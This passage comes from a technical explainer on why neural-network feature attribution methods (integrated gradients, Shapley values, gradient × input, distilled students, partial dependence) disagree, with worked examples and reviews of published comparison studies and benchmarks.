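$$\phi_i\left(x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_d^{m_d}\right) = \frac{m_i}{M}\,x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_d^{m_d}, \qquad M = m_1 + \dots + m_d.$$

At a point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the input, the slope with respect to a feature, multiplied by that feature's value at the input, is $m_i\alpha^{M-1}$ times the product's value at the input. Integrating over $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives the factor $1/M$. Gradient × input uses only the slope at $\alpha = 1$, so it lacks this factor. For $x_1x_2^2$ the exponents add up to 3, so its attributions add up to three times the product.

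Expected gradients applies the same rule from many baselines and averages the results. The interaction at (1, 1), measured from a baseline $(a, b)$, is $2b\,uv + uv^2$, where $u = 1 - a$ and $v = 1 - b$. The two terms average −2/3 and 4/3 over the baselines. The first splits equally, giving −1/3 to each feature, and the second splits one to two, giving 4/9 and 8/9. The totals are the 1/9 and 5/9 in the table.

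Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, on *analytic* functions (those that a Taylor series can represent), integrated gradients is the only method that follows the rule for products of powers and satisfies linearity and continuity. Continuity here means that the attributions for a function's Taylor polynomials around the baseline converge to the attributions for the function itself. A Taylor polynomial is a sum of products of powers, so the rule and linearity determine its attributions, and continuity extends the result to the function.

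The theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because they have kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest replacing each ReLU with a softplus, a smooth curve that can approximate it arbitrarily closely. This is of limited help, because a smooth function's Taylor series may converge only near the baseline. A sigmoid's series around zero converges only for inputs smaller than $\pi$ in absolute value, and the range for a softplus shrinks as the curve gets closer to a ReLU. Polynomials can approximate any function with continuous slopes, along with the slopes themselves, so the continuity condition would work better with these polynomials than with Taylor series.

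The exponent rule does not apply at a kink, but integrated gradients and Shapley values can still differ there. An example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives $x_2$ the whole output of 1, because $x_2$ is always the smaller feature along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example and print Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 and 1/2.

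### Which split is better

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider an equal split "unsophisticated" for a function like $x_1^{100}x_2$. At (2, 2), Shapley values give each feature half of the output, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ 100/101. Their objection makes sense when the question is about small changes, since lowering $x_1$ by 1% cuts the output by 63%, while lowering $x_2$ by 1% cuts it by only 1%. It makes less sense when the question is about removing a feature, because setting either one to zero eliminates the whole output.

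Exponents also depend on which quantity the data records. If the second column held $z = x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$, the example function would be $x_1 + x_1z$, and integrated gradients would return (3/2, 1/2), the same as the Shapley values. Recording a square's area instead of its side length changes the exponent, but changing units does not. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that a single best method exists.

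The two rules are more closely related than they look. Shapley values move each feature from its baseline to its actual value in one jump. Sundararajan and Najmi divide that change into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add the steps in random order. As $m$ grows, the random paths approach the straight line of integrated gradients. For the worked function, the share of $x_1x_2^2$ that goes to $x_1$ is

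$$\frac{2m + 1}{6m},$$

which is 1/2 for one step, 5/12 for two, 0.35 for ten and 1/3 in the limit. With the same baseline, then, the disagreement between the two methods comes entirely from the size of the steps.

### Fourteen methods as sets of weights

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of account to most of the well-known methods. It expands the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline. Terms with one feature are *independent effects*, terms with several are *interaction effects*, and each attribution is a weighted sum of both kinds.

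Their example is a classifier whose score for "study room" is 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each object is either present (1) or absent (0). When all three are present, the Shapley value of the book is 3 + 2/3. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, gives it 3 + 2. Occlusion also gives the desk and the lamp 2 each, so its attributions add up to 9 although the score is 5.

Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful method should account for nearly all the terms, give a feature no credit for terms it isn't part of, and give out each term exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods meet these requirements: Shapley values, integrated gradients, expected gradients, two versions of DeepLIFT, and Deep SHAP, which applies Shapley values layer by layer. Equal shares and shares by exponent both satisfy the requirements, so we can't use them to choose between the two. For the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$,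 shares of 1/3 each are as acceptable as 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5.

For methods that work backwards through a network, the weights describe a single layer and may not hold for the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi apply Deep SHAP to $x_1x_2x_3$, with all three features equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives those two features 1/4 each and $x_3$ 1/2. Ordinary Shapley values are 1/3 each, regardless of the order of multiplication.

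Deng and colleagues are also imprecise about gradient × input, which they say returns the first-order terms of the expansion. For the worked function, those terms around (0, 0) are 1 and 0, but the method returns 2 and 2 because it takes the slope at the input, not the baseline.

### Curves that agree although single attributions differ

At (1, 1) the additive student and the marginal Shapley values disagree about both features. Averaged over many inputs, they agree exactly if the features are independent. In that case, a Shapley value is the main effect $f_i$ plus an equal share of each of the feature's interactions. Hold $x_i$ fixed and average over all the other features. Every interaction involves at least one of them and averages to zero over it, so only the main effect is left:

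$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i(X) \mid X_i = x_i\right] = f_i(x_i).$$

This is also the best additive student's curve. *Partial dependence*, a third method, gives the same curve. It sets one feature to a chosen value in every record, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other values. As Hiabu and colleagues note, the result is the constant plus the main effect, so subtracting the average output leaves $f_i$.

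For $x_2$ in the worked function, the averaged Shapley values are zero everywhere, like the student's flat curve. An analyst who keeps only the averages therefore loses the same information that the student lacks.

The result depends on the features being independent. In the earlier example from Hiabu and colleagues, the function is $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ and the features have a correlation of 0.3. If the features are also normally distributed, the centred partial dependence curve for $x_1$ is the straight line $x_1$, the averaged Shapley values follow $x_1 + 0.3(x_1^2 - 1)$, and the best additive student has the curve $x_1 + 0.55(x_1^2 - 1)$.

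Averaging doesn't make gradient methods agree with the other methods, even when the features are independent. For the worked function, the expected gradients of $x_1$ average $11x_1/9$ instead of $4x_1/3$. The missing $x_1/9$ is in the attributions of $x_2$.

Gradient × input can give a different curve from the other methods even for a function of one feature. For $x^3$ on $[-1, 1]$, the other methods return the function itself, but gradient × input returns $x$ times $3x^2$, or $3x^3$. It can also change the curve's shape. The test functions of Tan and colleagues include the term $2\cos(\pi x_8)$, which falls from 2 to −2 as $x_8$ goes from 0 to 1. Gradient × input turns this term into $-2\pi x_8\sin(\pi x_8)$, which is zero at both ends. Averaging over inputs, as Tan and colleagues do to obtain a global explanation, doesn't correct these differences.

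### An interaction that leaves no trace

Tan and colleagues compared such curves on a function with known interactions. They added three interaction terms to $F_1$, the additive function from their earlier test:

$$F_2(x) = F_1(x) + x_1x_2 + |x_3|^{2|x_4|} + \sec(x_3x_5x_6).$$

The features were independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$. The researchers trained a network the same size as the large one in that test, then drew curves for it using partial dependence, averaged Shapley values and a distilled student made of trees.

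The three sets of curves nearly coincided. The term $x_1x_2$ can move the output by up to 1 in either direction, but it did not appear in the curves because it averages to zero over either feature. The second interaction added an upward-pointing cusp to the curve for $x_4$, because its average over $x_3$ is $1/(2|x_4| + 1)$, which falls from 1 at $x_4 = 0$ to 1/3 at either end of the range.

The derivation suggests that the small differences between the three methods' curves come from estimation. The formula has the cusp inside an interaction, but in the functional ANOVA it belongs to the main effect of $x_4$, so exact versions of all three methods would produce the same curve. Trees produce steps, and the averaged Shapley values used fewer points than partial dependence did. Tan and colleagues conclude instead that the methods absorb interactions in slightly different ways, but the estimation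 explanation is simpler. They also mention a difference between conditional and marginal distributions, but the two are the same when the features are independent.

Finding $x_1x_2$ requires looking at individual Shapley values. The term contributes $x_1x_2/2$ to the Shapley values of both $x_1$ and $x_2$, so at $x_1 = 1$ the values for $x_1$ should spread from 1/2 below the curve to 1/2 above it.

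### Dividing the data until explanations agree

If interactions cause the disagreement, one remedy is to look for parts of the data where the interactions are weak, which Herbinger and colleagues developed GRANITE to do. They distinguish three kinds of effect by how much of each interaction a feature receives. The last column uses marginal masking.

| Effect | Definition | Share of an interaction among $\lvert S\rvert$ features | Worked function at (1, 1) |
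|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$ | 0 | 4/3, 0 |
| Partial | Shapley value | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 5/3, 1/3 |
| Full | $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ | 1 | 2, 2/3 |

Their first theorem concerns two explanations with the same masking. If these give weights $w_S$ and $w'_S$ to the interaction $\Delta(S)$, the difference between their attributions is

$$\phi_i - \phi'_i = \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \geq 2} (w_S - w'_S)\,\Delta(S).$$

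For $x_1$ in the worked function, the full effect exceeds the Shapley value by $(1 - 1/2) \cdot 2/3 = 1/3$. Another theorem covers two explanations that divide interactions the same way but mask features differently, one conditionally and one marginally. For a single prediction, the difference between their attributions equals the same attribution rule applied to the gap between the two masked outputs. If that gap is zero for every set of features, the attributions agree.

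Herbinger and colleagues say that disagreement comes solely from interactions and masking, but this is partly true by definition because they count only differences due to those two choices. Their framework also leaves out gradient methods. Integrated gradients can give 1/3 of an interaction to one feature and 2/3 to the other, which no single weight for the pair can represent.

They illustrate both causes with the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$. The input $x_1$ has a standard normal distribution, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_4$ is normal with mean $x_3$. The full effect of $x_1$ is $3x_1x_2$, but its pure effect is zero because that term averages to zero over $x_2$. Splitting the data by $x_2$ removes the disagreement, because both effects are then $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$. For $x_4$, the marginal effect is $2x_4$, but the conditional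 effect has an extra term because $x_4$ carries information about $x_3$. Splitting by $x_3$ removes that term.

GRANITE looks for such splits automatically. It grows a decision tree, trying many cuts on every feature and keeping the one that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen explanations. It stops at a maximum depth or when a region would contain too few records, then undoes splits that helped too little. To limit computation, the software usually compares pure and full effects, since the share of an interaction that Shapley values give a feature lies between the two. This still requires swapping each feature between every pair of records. With 1,000 records and ten features, it takes ten million model outputs unless the model's structure allows shortcuts.

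Herbinger and colleagues tried the method on the Bikeshare data. For a gradient-boosted model, it split on working day and hour, whose interaction an additive student averages away. They also measured how much disagreement remained for a neural network. The table gives this as a percentage of the original disagreement on the test set, averaged over five runs.

| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
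|---|---|---|---|
| Pure and full effects on predictions | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Pure and full importance for accuracy | 36% | 12% | 3% |
| Marginal and conditional pure effects on predictions | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Marginal and conditional full importance for accuracy | 21% | 9% | 2% |

Eight regions therefore removed most of the disagreement, though each row comes from a separate search. The experiments reduced either interactions or the effects of masking, and reducing both at once could require many more regions. The method also works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of records, and Herbinger and colleagues have applied it only to tabular data.

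An explanation can include pairwise terms for interactions that vary smoothly and use splits only for more complicated ones. In one test, the model was $x_1 + 0.7x_1x_2$ for $x_3 \geq 0$ and $-x_1 + 0.7x_1x_4$ otherwise. A single split at $x_3 = 0$ left two regions with simple formulas.

Agreement within a region also has a drawback, because each attribution now compares the input with the average for its region. In the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, the Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ are 1.5 each when computed over all the data. Within the region $x_2 = 1$, $x_1$ gets 3 and $x_2$ gets 0, because $x_2$ no longer varies.

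The worked function has a smooth interaction, and splitting its input range can even reverse the ranking of the features. Cutting the range of $x_1$ into eight equal slices reduces the average squared gap between pure and full effects to 1/64 of its original size. When $x_1$ is restricted to the range from 3/4 to 1, the pure effects at (1, 1) are 1/6 for $x_1$ and 7/12 for $x_2$, and the full effects are 1/4 and 2/3. The two explanations nearly agree, and both rank $x_2$ well above $x_1$ because every input in this range already has a high $x_1$. Anyone reporting a regional attribution should therefore also report the region and its average output.

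### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When two explanations of the same prediction differ, it helps to check the possible causes in order, changing one setting at a time and recomputing.

1. Check that both explain the same output, meaning the same class and either the logit or the probability for both.
2. Use the same baseline, or the same sample of baselines. For an additive student, this means fitting it to inputs from that sample. If the sums of the attributions still differ, at least one method isn't complete, as with additive students, LIME and gradient × input. Equal sums don't prove that the baselines match. In the worked function, the output at (0, 0) happens to equal the average output.
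3. Use the same masking. If switching between marginal and conditional values changes the attributions, the features are dependent.
4. Look for interactions by computing the pure and full effect of every feature. For $d$ features this takes $2d + 2$ values of $v$, or 50 for the 24 features of the FICO data. A gap between the two effects means that the feature interacts with others at this input, and pairwise interaction values can show which ones. A zero gap is less conclusive, because several interactions can cancel. If there are no interactions at all, Shapley values and integrated gradients from the same baseline must agree.
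5. Measure the estimation error. Repeat the sampling with new random draws, use more steps for integrated gradients, and refit any student on a different sample. A difference no larger than the variation between repeats needs no other explanation.

Suppose one analyst reports marginal Shapley values of (5/3, 1/3) for the worked function, and another reports integrated gradients of (4/3, 2/3) from the baseline (0, 0). Both explain the same output and sum to 2, but the values for $x_1$ differ by 1/3. Recomputing the Shapley values from (0, 0) gives (3/2, 1/2), so half of that difference comes from the baseline. The other half comes from the interaction $x_1x_2^2$, because Shapley values assign half of it to $x_1$ and integrated gradients assign a third.

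The analysts could also have kept the data as the baseline and first changed the method from Shapley values to expected gradients. The sharing rule would then account for 2/9 of the difference and the baseline for 1/9. The two causes interact, so how much of the disagreement each explains depends on which one the analysts change first.

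## How far the three families agree on real networks

We can explain every difference between methods exactly on the worked function. A trained network has many more features and no readable formula, so we have to measure how much the methods differ. Tan and colleagues compared all three families on networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, trained on five tabular datasets. Each method had to produce one curve per feature.

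A distilled student and partial dependence produce curves directly. SHAP and gradient × input give local attributions, so the researchers averaged these at each value of a feature to get curves. They then added up each method's curves to predict new records, and compared the predictions with the true labels and with the network's outputs.

The first table gives the accuracy on the true labels. Bikeshare and Loan are regression problems, so their columns show root-mean-square errors. The other three columns show the AUC, the percentage chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Magic is a dataset of telescope signals.

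| | Bikeshare (error) | Loan (error) | Magic (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | FICO (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| Student, trees | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| Student, splines | 0.98 | 2.34 | 90.58 | 82.12 | 79.51 |
| Averaged SHAP | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
| Averaged gradient × input | 1.25 | 6.04 | 80.95 | 81.88 | 79.28 |
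| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |

The second table gives the root-mean-square difference from the network's outputs, which are logits for the last three datasets.

| | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Student, splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
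| Averaged gradient × input | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

The students came closest to the network on every dataset. On Pneumonia and FICO the accuracies were nearly tied, but on Pneumonia the students' outputs were clearly closer to the network's. AUC does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the cases. Some explanations predicted the labels slightly better than the network did, but that does not make them better explanations of the network.

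### What these scores favour

Tan and colleagues conclude that distillation is better for global explanations and SHAP for local ones. They add that the students' lead is unsurprising, because only the students are trained to reproduce the network. The second table measures the quantity that a student minimises, though on new records. The first measures something close to it, because the network's outputs are close to the labels. The comparison therefore shows that an analyst who wants an additive approximation of a network should fit one directly, but it doesn't show that the student's curves divide credit among the features better.

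Correlated features can give the student a much lower error even when every method is exact. In the earlier example $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$, with normally distributed features and a correlation of 0.3, the exact curves have errors of 1.74 for the student, 1.82 for averaged Shapley values and 2.09 for partial dependence. At a correlation of 0.9, the errors are 0.28, 0.38 and 2.69. When the two features move together, their product behaves much like a square, which the student can fit with single-feature curves. Partial dependence changes one feature while holding the others fixed, so it correctly produces a straight line for each feature, which gives a larger error.

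A tie is also hard to interpret. On the worked function, all four methods have the same curves after averaging and therefore the same error, 0.17, even though SHAP, gradient × input and the student divide the prediction at (1, 1) differently.

The fidelity scores are more useful for estimating how far apart the explanations are. If the student is close to the best additive fit, the squared error of any other additive explanation is the student's squared error plus the squared distance between the two. By this estimate, the distance between the summed SHAP curves and the student's is about 0.27 on Bikeshare, about 4.5 on Loan (more than twice the student's own error), and less than 0.1 on FICO.

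The gap on Loan depends on the network. When Tan and colleagues explained a network trained on the same data but with a single layer of eight units, the errors in predicting the labels were 2.82 for both students, 2.87 for averaged SHAP, 2.84 for averaged gradient × input and 3.00 for partial dependence. The correlations between features were the same for both networks, so they can't alone explain the difference. The larger network probably learned stronger interactions, or gave erratic outputs on the spliced inputs that SHAP and partial dependence use but the student's training doesn't.

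Averaging also puts SHAP at a disadvantage, because it discards the part of each attribution that depends on the other features. With the individual SHAP values, the error falls from 1.02 to 0.37 on Bikeshare and from 5.10 to 1.99 on Loan, about the same as the network's own errors. The individual values predict as well as the network because completeness makes them sum to its output for each record, so the lower error isn't evidence for SHAP either. A method that gave the whole difference from the average output to one randomly chosen feature would have the same error.

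### One failure and one shared finding

Gradient × input failed badly on Magic when Tan and colleagues explained the eight-unit network. Its fidelity error was 35.4, compared with 1.1 for the students and 1.3 for averaged SHAP. Of the individual gradients, 99% lay between −5.6 and 6, but 3 were above 1,000 and 13 were below −1,000. These 16 gradients produced extreme predictions for several records. The AUC was less affected, at 84.5 compared with 90.4 for the students, because a few extreme scores change the order of only a few cases.

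A steep slope over a tiny region hardly affects a network's output, but gradient × input extends that slope to an input of zero. Tan and colleagues warn that this could happen with any network whose gradients can become very large, such as an overfitted one, so it is worth checking the largest gradients before averaging. For the larger network on Magic, gradient × input matched the network more closely than partial dependence did.

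On FICO, all the methods showed the same unexpected upward trend for the months since an applicant last opened an account. This makes it unlikely that the trend is an artifact of the student model. But the methods' results are not independent, because many of the FICO curves are almost straight, and for an exactly linear network all these methods return lines with the same slopes. The researchers' direct check on the network is stronger evidence.

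### Measuring agreement between local attributions

Most other comparisons look at local attributions, and most compare rankings of features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as a disagreement. All but one said that the values from different methods aren't directly comparable, and that they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what signs.

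Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the overlap between the top $k$ features of two explanations $A$ and $B$, ranked by absolute size:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}.$$

*Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and $d$ is the number of features. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

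The last column of the table gives the average score of two unrelated explanations, assuming that positive and negative signs are equally likely. The scores are for seven features and $k = 5$, the settings Krishna and colleagues used for one of their datasets.

| Measure | What it counts | Score by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top fives | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top fives with the same sign | 0.36 |
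| Rank agreement | Features in the same position in both top fives | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features in the same position with the same sign | 0.07 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the whole rankings | 0 |

When five features are chosen from seven, chance alone would produce a feature agreement of 0.7, and the lowest possible score is 0.6. The chance level falls as the total number of features grows, so scores from datasets with different numbers of features aren't comparable.

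Rank correlation counts swaps among unimportant features as heavily as swaps at the top. Suppose only two of 20 features matter, and two methods both rank those two first and second but order the rest at random. The rank correlation then averages 0.27, although the methods agree on everything important. Top-$k$ overlap avoids this problem if $k$ is small, but a tiny change in attribution near the cut-off can move a feature into or out of the top $k$.

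Rankings can also hide large differences in attribution. For the worked function at (1, 1), the additive student, integrated gradients and SHAP all rank $x_1$ above $x_2$, so their rank correlation is perfect, even though the student assigns nothing to $x_2$ and integrated gradients assigns it a third of the output.

A feature's gradient and Shapley value can have opposite signs without either method being wrong. If a network's score rises with income and an applicant earns less than average, the gradient for income is positive because a higher income would raise the score, but the Shapley value is negative because the applicant's present income has lowered it.

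### Six local methods compared

Krishna and colleagues compared one distillation-based method, LIME, with KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients. They used enough samples for each method's attributions to settle, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement.

One network used seven features of criminal defendants to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial score for reoffending risk, was high or low. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. The plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.

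Even a linear model produces these two groups. If the output is $3x_1 + x_2$, the gradient at (0.1, 2) is (3, 1), while gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero both give (0.3, 2). The gradient ranks features by how sensitive the output is to them, and the other two methods rank them by how much they contributed to it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may increase with a model's complexity, since the disagreement they found for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression. But logistic regression has no interactions in its logit, so much of the disagreement must have another source.

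An older type of language network sorted sentences from news articles into four topics, with each word as a feature. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. That is severe disagreement, though chance alone would give only about 0.02, since sentences averaged about 44 words. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4.

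On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which attributed the output to whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The regions came from outlines included in the image collection. Such outlines usually divide a photograph into only a few parts, which makes high agreement easier. For individual pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001.

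In a separate survey, 14 people who used explanations at work said they had run into such disagreements. Half chose between methods by personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. When participants saw two conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time when it was one of the two, and gradient × input 7% of the time. Many said only that SHAP or LIME was better for tabular data, which is no reason to trust a particular attribution.

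### Disagreement without error

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) reproduces the disagreement on COMPAS but explains it mainly by differences in baseline. Suppose a feature averages 2 and adds its own value to the output. For a record where it equals 2, a zero baseline gives it an attribution of 2, and a baseline at the average gives it 0. The feature could therefore rank first with one baseline and last with the other. Across many records, however, its two sets of attributions always differ by 2, so they are perfectly correlated.

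They therefore measured correlation across records, one feature at a time. They simulated data in which the outcome was a sum of 12 single-feature effects plus noise. The effects were linear, piecewise linear or discontinuous. They trained 200 networks for each setting and compared the attributions with the true effects on 1,000 new records.

The methods' accuracy depended heavily on how the data was prepared. Most methods tracked the true effects closely when the researchers rescaled each numerical feature to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gave each category its own yes/no column. Without scaling, or with each feature only divided by its largest absolute value, zero was no longer a typical value, and methods with a zero baseline did worse, especially on non-linear effects. Integrated gradients recovered when its baseline was the average input. Numbering the categories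 1, 2, 3 and so on caused similar problems for methods with a zero baseline.

Plain gradients did badly throughout, as expected of a method that measures slopes. In another test, the task was to use each record's largest attributions to find the 10 of 20 features that affected the outcome. Here plain gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects, because a coefficient is the same for every record, while a feature's contribution is close to zero whenever its value is near the baseline. For non-linear effects and large samples, a method that averages DeepLIFT over many baselines did better. A method's success in one test is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in the other.

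Koenen and Wright show convincingly that different baselines can make correct methods disagree. Their evidence that baselines are the main cause is weaker, because their simulations left out interactions and correlated features, the other usual causes. Correlation can also miss a difference in how methods divide an interaction between features. In the worked function with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives $x_2$ two thirds of $x_1x_2^2$ and Shapley values give it half. The two sets of attributions to $x_2$ have a correlation of 1 across records, although those from integrated gradients are a third larger.

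Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only when the methods share a value function, baseline, path and distribution of masked inputs. Comparing a plain gradient with KernelSHAP fails this test. Comparing two runs of integrated gradients can also fail it if their baselines differ. They cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues, which found that switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the signs of most features' attributions. Taken literally, the condition is too strict, because two methods that match in all these respects can differ in little besides estimation error. Matching only the output, baseline and masking still allows a useful comparison, which shows how each method divides interaction effects among features.

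The choice of explanation can still do harm. A rejected loan applicant who receives a ranking of features by sensitivity may mistake it for a ranking by contribution. Even when two methods differ for a legitimate reason, either can still be computed badly.

### Different summaries of the same attributions

Global rankings add another source of disagreement, because they require summarising thousands of local attributions. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) ranked features from the same SHAP values in four ways: by average absolute value (the usual default), by full range, by range without the most extreme 5% at each end, and by how often a feature was among a record's top three.

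In a model that predicted from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by average absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain mattered more than weekly working hours on average (0.73 against 0.43), but not for most people. It was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours.

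Okeson and colleagues showed seven experienced users of such tools the default ranking, then all four. The extra rankings made the users less sure of what the model had learned. Five looked into why the rankings differed, or planned to, as a way of understanding or debugging the model. One noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an almost impossible value that probably meant missing or mistyped data. The users also worried about how long the comparison would take. The study was small, and every participant saw the default ranking first, but the changes in the rankings don't depend on the interviews.

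### Disagreement within one method

Repeated runs of the same method can also rank features differently. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same predictions. For a transformer network on two of the datasets, the top feature on average came first in 96% to 97% of runs. On a third dataset, about credit, it came first in only 70% of runs, or 80% with a better way of choosing the background records. The sizes of the attributions often changed little, but features with similar attributions swapped places.

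*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) accounts for random variation by comparing each explainer with itself under different random seeds. It treats a change as large only if it exceeds 95% of the differences that the seeds alone produce. Before comparing SHAP with LIME, it also divides the attributions by the sum of their absolute values, because the two methods use different units.

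Retraining the model adds more variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and compared their SHAP rankings. Two measurements of cell nuclei, the worst perimeter and the worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. The paper calls such a ranking an artefact of the training seed. The ranking may still describe one particular model correctly, but it is almost no evidence of which measurement matters for cancer. For the same reason, it matters little if two methods rank near-duplicate features in opposite orders.

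Even so, differences between methods can be larger than a few swaps. In a study of credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. They ordered 20 of the 28 pairs among those eight the same way, but eight features are too few to rule out chance. The rank correlation covered only these shared features, so it left out the most striking disagreement, which was that LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

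### Raising agreement on purpose

In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) tried to reduce disagreement between attribution methods. They compared DeepLIFT, LIME, expected gradients and attention weights on two networks that summarise news, using 500 articles for each network. The methods disagreed significantly about which sentences mattered. The researchers then grouped each article's sentences by meaning, had the network summarise each group separately, and explained those summaries instead. Agreement rose significantly. But the methods were no longer explaining the original summaries, and they had fewer sentences to rank each time, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

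*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explainers to the network's training objective. This could help a developer who wants a model that is easier to explain. But a high agreement score may then reflect this training, and two explainers that agree can still both miss an input the network relies on.

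## Testing attributions against known answers

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared three attribution methods inside a language model. The methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the measured effects of changing the features. Testing whether an explanation is correct therefore requires comparing it with something other than another explanation, and every available comparison favours some methods over others.

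### Data with a known formula

One test is to generate data from a formula, train a network on it, and check whether the attributions identify the features in the formula. Katakam used this test to compare the AGOP-IxG gradient filter with four established methods. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, 20 features and three classes. Only five features mattered in the linear and sparse nonlinear tasks, and six in the interaction task. SHAP here means Deep SHAP with 200 background records. The table gives the average rank correlation with the known answers, then the share of attribution that went to irrelevant features.

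| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71, 6.6% | 0.52, 24.4% | 0.53, 40.2% |
| SHAP | 0.64, 16.0% | 0.51, 40.9% | 0.47, 49.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56, 24.5% | 0.40, 45.3% | 0.43, 52.6% |
| Gradient × input | 0.52, 29.9% | 0.40, 46.1% | 0.43, 53.6% |
| LIME | 0.70, 17.2% | 0.36, 61.9% | 0.23, 62.9% |

LIME's linear student did well on the linear task and badly on the others. On the interaction task, it put 62.9% of its attribution on irrelevant features. This is only slightly better than no explanation, since spreading the attribution evenly over all features would have put 70% on irrelevant ones.

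The correlations understate how well the methods rank the relevant features, because many features tie at zero in the answer keys. In the linear task, 15 features tie at zero, and a method that ranks the other five perfectly but gives those 15 tiny non-zero amounts scores only 0.76. In the sparse task, each class's score depends on only two or three features, so such a method can score at most 0.52 or 0.62, respectively. SHAP's 0.51 is therefore close to the best possible score.

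The answer key is also debatable. For the two nonlinear tasks, Katakam computed it as gradient × input on the true formula. For the worked function at (1, 1), such a key would give each feature half the credit, so the Shapley values of 5/3 and 1/3 would count as wrong. Gradient × input still scored poorly because it uses the trained network's gradients, which are noisier than the formula's.

The networks also didn't learn the formula exactly. Katakam had added noise that changed some labels, yet the networks fitted all their training examples, and they reached only about 85% accuracy on new ones in the nonlinear tasks. To fit the wrong labels, a network has to use something outside the formula, quite possibly the irrelevant features. Some of the attribution to those features may therefore describe the network correctly. A method that filters it out will look better than it is, because the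 benchmark measures how well a method recovers the formula behind the data, which is not quite the same as how well it explains the network.

Building the network by hand removes this gap. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides small networks with specified weights, so their functions are known exactly. The correct attributions still depend on the chosen baseline.

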